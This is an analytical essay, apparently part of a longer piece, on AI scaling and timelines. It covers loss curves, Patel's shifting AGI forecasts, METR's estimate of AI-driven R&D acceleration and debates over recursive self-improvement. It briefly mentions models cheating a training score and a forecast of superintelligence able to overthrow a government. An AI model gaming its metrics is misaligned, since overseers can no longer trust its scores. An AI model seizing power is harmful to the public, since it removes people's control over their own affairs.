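overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Turned back into probabilities, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 percent, GPT-4 gave it 40 percent and the mathematical model 47 percent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50 percent. These are small differences for such large changes in what the models can do, which is what Believer would have predicted and what Skeptic found hard to credit.

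Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's log-perplexity to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second. So the 2024 reports were right about OpenAI at the time, and the slowdown lasted until early 2026.

The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, the steep rise reflects delayed progress, and the average from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model would be a better guide to the underlying pace. That average is about 0.04 a year (0.15 over three and a half years), twice the old rate but only about a quarter of the new one. The objection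 is plausible, and only data from 2027 will settle it.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A bigger limitation for the essay's debate is that OpenAI plotted loss against time, while Believer's law relates loss to compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the recent drop came from scale and how much from better data or methods.

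The curve also doesn't show which abilities will arrive when. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a gap in Believer's case, which depends on lower loss bringing particular abilities, such as doing AI research.

### Compression and insight

Believer also argues from theory that a model's understanding grows as its loss falls. Any program that predicts text can compress it, because its loss on a token, in bits, is also the space it needs to store that token. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 could store a million tokens of the company's code in about 1.31 million bits, and the 0.76 model could do it in 1.10 million. Memorising old text doesn't save bits on unseen text, so a model has to find regularities that carry over. Believer says the most efficient way to compress a physics textbook is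 to understand the physics. He adds that training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, as if they had extracted a logic common to both.

His evidence is an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a second, simpler network, which could tell from the first one's internal activity which squares were black, white or empty. (The essay says they read the model's weights, but the weights stay fixed during a game.) That alone would show only that the information was there, not that the model used it. But when the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board, so it was using its internal board to choose moves. Othello has only 64 squares and fixed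 rules, though, so the result can't show that a model trained on the internet has an equally accurate picture of the world.

Skeptic accepts that models compress but denies that this makes them intelligent. He argues that Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing it afterwards did not make him cleverer. Likewise, Plato was not stupid for lacking modern biology. In a language model, he says, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, does the compressing, and the model is only the result.

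ARC-AGI-3 tests this fairly directly, because the model's parameters stay fixed while it plays. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The model did this compression itself. The games are simple, but Skeptic's distinction no longer separates models from people as cleanly as it did in 2023.

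He also doubts that gradient descent could produce a discovery like relativity. Gradient descent improves a model a little at each step, whereas Einstein had to pick the right equations from many alternatives that were all equally wrong. This may be true of training, but a trained model can propose an idea, test it and discard it without changing its parameters, and thousands of copies can do so at once.

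### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, the result came from the steep end of the loss curve.

The case rests on more than one theorem. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture by July, and Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in December. Outside mathematics, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its models solved two open problems in black hole physics.

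This is very hard to reconcile with Skeptic's suggestion that models only recall and interpolate. Ord objects more narrowly that proving something is different from asking a new question. People had posed all of these problems before any model solved them. Relativity began when Einstein questioned what it means for two events to happen at the same time, a problem nobody had set him. Models have yet to show much ability to ask new questions, and it is hard to see what benchmark would reveal it.

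Models also fall short in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Patel likewise says that a model that can solve a Millennium problem still can't do his video editor's job. Unlike a proof, which has a fixed goal and can be checked, that job requires learning one person's taste over months from scattered feedback. Skeptic had warned in 2023 that models have very few examples of work on that scale to learn from.

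## What did the argument imply for the arrival of AGI?

In *Will scaling work?*, Believer's forecast starts from the jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which was far better and used only about 100 times as much compute. He says the world could scale GPT-4 up another 10,000 times before spending even 1 percent of its GDP. He calls the result "GPT-6 level" because each new GPT number stands for a factor of 100. With better algorithms, training methods and chips, the same money would produce a GPT-8, which would perform like GPT-4 scaled up 100 million times. Millions of copies of GPT-8 would then do AI research, which would make GPT-9 cheaper to build, and so on.

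The essay's cost estimates are about right. Believer says GPT-4 cost 0.03 percent of Microsoft's yearly revenue, or about $64 million. A training run costing ten thousand times as much would come to $640 billion, about 0.6 percent of world GDP in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which would raise the larger run's share to about 1 percent.

Believer gives no date for GPT-8, but one can be estimated. Patel later put the growth in leading models' training compute at a little over fourfold a year. If algorithms also become 2.5 to 6 times as efficient each year, as the estimates discussed earlier suggest, the combined gain is 10 to 24 times a year. At that rate, the 100-million-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-8 would take six to eight years from GPT-4's release, so GPT-8 would arrive between 2029 and 2031.

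It is much harder to say what GPT-8 could do. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 79 percent of the reducible loss, and a 100-million-fold increase leaves 40 percent. Believer is betting that automating AI research will take at most four more improvements as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He admits that GPT-8 might be only slightly better than GPT-4, but sees no reason to expect that.

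### Railways, telephones and primates

Believer cites two precedents to show that societies will pay for this. British railway investment peaked at 7 percent of GDP in 1847, and American telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after a 1996 law opened up their industry. The telecommunications spending averaged about $100 billion a year, or a little over 1 percent of American GDP.

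These examples show that investors will put several percent of a country's income into a new technology before they know whether it will be profitable. They are weaker evidence that the spending will last. Both booms ended in crashes that ruined many investors, though the tracks and cables stayed useful for decades. AI chips and trained models go out of date within a few years, so a crash halfway to GPT-8 would leave much less for the next investor to build on. Railway investment was also spread across hundreds of separate lines, each of which could earn money by itself, while Believer's budget might go into a single training run.

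Patel's comparison with primate brains is about ability. He says chimpanzees must have failures of reasoning far more embarrassing than the reversal curse, yet "3x scale plus some finetuning" was enough to fix them. He also compares synthetic data to human evolution, in which language and intelligence each made the other more useful.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a silly mistake as proof of a permanent limit, but it can't support a forecast. Brain size and training compute clearly aren't interchangeable. If they were, and tripling a brain separates people from chimpanzees, the hundredfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should have produced a much larger jump than it did. The "finetuning" also took several million years of evolution, which may have changed far more about the brain than its size.

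### Seventy percent by 2040

Speaking for himself after the debate, Patel gives a 70 percent chance that scaling, algorithmic progress and hardware advances "will get us to AGI by 2040." He gives a 30 percent chance that Skeptic is right and language models, and anything even roughly like them, will fail.

Patel's prediction would still come true if companies stopped building bigger models and reached AGI through better algorithms. This matters because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, which is only a few times what outsiders estimate for GPT-4.

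The two options also don't cover every outcome. A language model might lead to AGI after 2040, which fits neither option, so the probabilities should add up to less than 100 percent. Skeptic might also be right about language models while a quite different design succeeds by 2040. The 30 percent is therefore not Patel's estimate of the probability that AGI won't exist in 2040.

Patel also says that if synthetic data fails, models will never get near the irreducible loss. His 70 percent chance of AGI by 2040 therefore can't be higher than his chance that synthetic data works. If he put that chance at 80 percent, for example, he must have thought AGI by 2040 was 87.5 percent likely once synthetic data worked (0.7 divided by 0.8). RL on checkable answers succeeded publicly about a year later, which should have made him more confident.

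Patel's most confident claim is that some amount of scaling would be enough for AGI. He thinks this is "pretty clear" because a model at the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive labour. But under a power law, loss only approaches that limit as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute, so the claim is no reason to expect AGI by 2040 in particular.

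One commenter complained that the conclusion "basically throws all this reasoning out of the window" and looks at track records. The commenter thought track records were a reasonable basis for a forecast, but that relying on them made the debate seem pointless. He or she suggested scoring specific predictions systematically instead.

The complaint is mostly fair. Patel keeps Skeptic's points about synthetic data and benchmarks, but his main positive evidence is that believers in scaling had predicted recent progress and skeptics had not. He names three believers who were right, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, but doesn't count any who were wrong.

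Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later did something close to what the commenter wanted. He scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. This supports Patel's decision to trust confident researchers who couldn't tell him their reasons, although 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2040.

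### Learning on the job

Patel became more cautious in 2025, when he argued on the Limitless Podcast that compute could not keep growing fourfold a year beyond 2028, or 2030 at the latest. Believer's own figures imply the same date. If a training run cost $64 million in 2023 and the price rose fourfold every year, it would reach 1 percent of world GDP in about 2030, so the room for growth that reassured Believer would last only about seven years.

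In June 2025 Patel raised another objection in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. They also didn't improve with practice. A model might learn his taste during a session, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

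Patel calls the missing ability continual learning. To explain it, he imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next one. Nobody could learn the saxophone from those notes, however good they became, but users can teach a model only by improving its written instructions. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, fewer than 25 percent of white-collar jobs would disappear.

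Even so, his dates were fairly early. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

That is surprisingly close to his 2023 forecast. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, 70 percent by the end of 2040 would mean about 7 percent a year, and the cumulative chance would pass 50 percent in 2033. But Patel expected the yearly chance to fall sharply after 2030, when compute could no longer grow so fast and researchers would have found the easier improvements to algorithms.

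Two replies under the essay anticipated Patel's later change of mind. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agreed with much of the essay but expected AI to be superhuman at programming by about 2028, and to speed up research so much that continual learning would follow the same year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the gap between how well models and people learn was a matter of degree. In his view, models are bad at judging their own work and gain too little from each attempt. He estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3e23 FLOP. A training run of 1e27 FLOP is more than 3,000 times that, so a model that learned as efficiently as a person would quickly become far more capable than a person. But he expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn that efficiently.

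Patel rejected that order of events in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which AI models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this work was pointless if AI models would soon learn on the job, as people do without rehearsing every program they may one day use. If the models wouldn't soon learn that way, he argued, AGI was not close.

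Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist who spends part of her work deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so training a model for each would be impractical. The example is persuasive about ordinary jobs, but it is weaker evidence about how far off AGI is, because an AI company may train its models to use Excel now simply to earn money before a model that learns better arrives.

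One reply was that companies only needed to build a superhuman AI researcher, which would then invent continual learning. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had worked on without success for most of a century. He still expected AGI within a decade or two. By AGI he now meant something like completely automating 95 percent of knowledge work.

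### Superintelligence by 2030

Eleven months later, he accepted the plan he had found implausible. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence to follow by 2030, or even in 2027.

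His forecasts use different milestones, so the dates don't form a single series.

| Date | What AI would be able to do | Patel's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Automate most cognitive labour (AGI) | 70 percent by 2040 |
| June 2025 | Do a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| June 2025 | Learn any white-collar job as well as a person does | Even odds by 2032 |
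| December 2025 | Completely automate 95 percent of knowledge work (AGI) | Within a decade or two |
| November 2026 | Match the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| November 2026 | Match or beat the best experts in every field (superintelligence) | By 2030 |

The last ability is the most demanding in the table, and Patel expects it before the date by which he once gave AI even odds of learning an office job. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. In about two years, models had gone from struggling with school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem, without the continual learning he had thought so important.

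He argues that AI research suits them even better. In mathematics, a new concept such as group theory matters more than the answer to any one conjecture, and models have shown little sign of inventing such concepts. AI companies, by contrast, want methods that produce better models and don't need a theory of why they work, so trying huge numbers of ideas is valuable in itself.

Patel's example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes it could have been invented two years earlier, because many people already saw attention, its central mechanism, as a good way to pass information across long texts. A persistent system that knew all the relevant work might have put the pieces together sooner. But the right pieces are easier to pick out in hindsight. In 2015 a researcher would have faced many plausible combinations,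 and testing each at scale takes far more resources than checking a proof.

Patel next argues that a narrow skill, AI research, would lead to general progress. In his reply to critics, he says that current models are still worse than people at almost everything. He expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so he is forecasting roughly a sixfold speedup. He expects the resulting systems to learn as people do and to be much better at everything, just as GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything.

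### How much faster is AI research already?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined computing budgets, staff surveys and unreleased models' scores. The work took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

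The comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Mowshowitz says that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He adds that progress in the public models alone could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

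The doubling is far from certain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

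The share due to AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model by Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research. For labour alone to double the pace, it has to grow 3.5-fold. If compute also doubles, doubling labour is enough. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's point concerns all the compute researchers use, including for trying out ideas.

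Patel also cites the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures show how much the companies use AI, but they don't measure how much faster it makes them.

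### Can a model measure its own progress?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest part. Before a model can improve its score, someone has to define one that captures what people want and that the model can't cheat. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such measures, and finding the data for them, is most of the work of making AGI.

Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss on unseen text. A company could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that methods that improve one score tend to help with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first trained reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful for much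 more.

The point about methods is strong, but the list of measures is less convincing. Loss doesn't measure what RL adds, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. The other tests measure performance on tasks that have right answers, and none would show whether a model had become a better video editor.

Patel says that most improvements in pretraining text came from better filtering and synthetic data, work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. That may be true of pretraining, but RL still depends on experts whom companies pay to write examples. If AI researchers can't replace those experts, progress outside mathematics and programming will be slower than Patel expects.

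Lambert (2026) had reached a different conclusion a month before Patel's essay, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, because training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure and models can therefore improve them. He thinks AI could also automate research on architecture and data selection for today's kind of model in two or three years. But he expects this to produce cheaper but similar models, which may have no economically valuable superhuman abilities beyond mathematics and coding.

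Patel's answer to Wu also applies here, since he expects better learning methods to carry over to other subjects. The transformer and reasoning models are good precedents for that, but faster code for chips and lower costs are not. It is unclear how much of the current acceleration consists of these efficiency gains.

### Other forecasters

METR's report changed several forecasts at once. Even in its most aggressive model, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. METR's estimate implies roughly that speedup, since 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be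 able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, told Patel there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. These forecasts are not fully independent evidence for Patel's, because Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single influence on theirs, and Patel cites it too.

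Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the disagreement on Patel's podcast on 27 November. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo sees an over 50 percent chance, and Erdil about a 20 percent chance, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's own figure is 10 to 20 percent over three years.

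They disagree mainly about whether better software could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of chips. In Greenblatt's formula, a sixfold increase in pace without extra compute requires about 26 times as much research labour. AI could supply that labour if companies ran enough copies, but the copies need the same chips as the companies' experiments. The formula also assumes that extra researchers keep helping at the same rate, however long they have to wait for results. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence for a feedback loop that would produce ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks such a loop is more likely than not, and that problems such as inefficient learning would then disappear fairly quickly.

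Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, the last year of Patel's original forecast. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.
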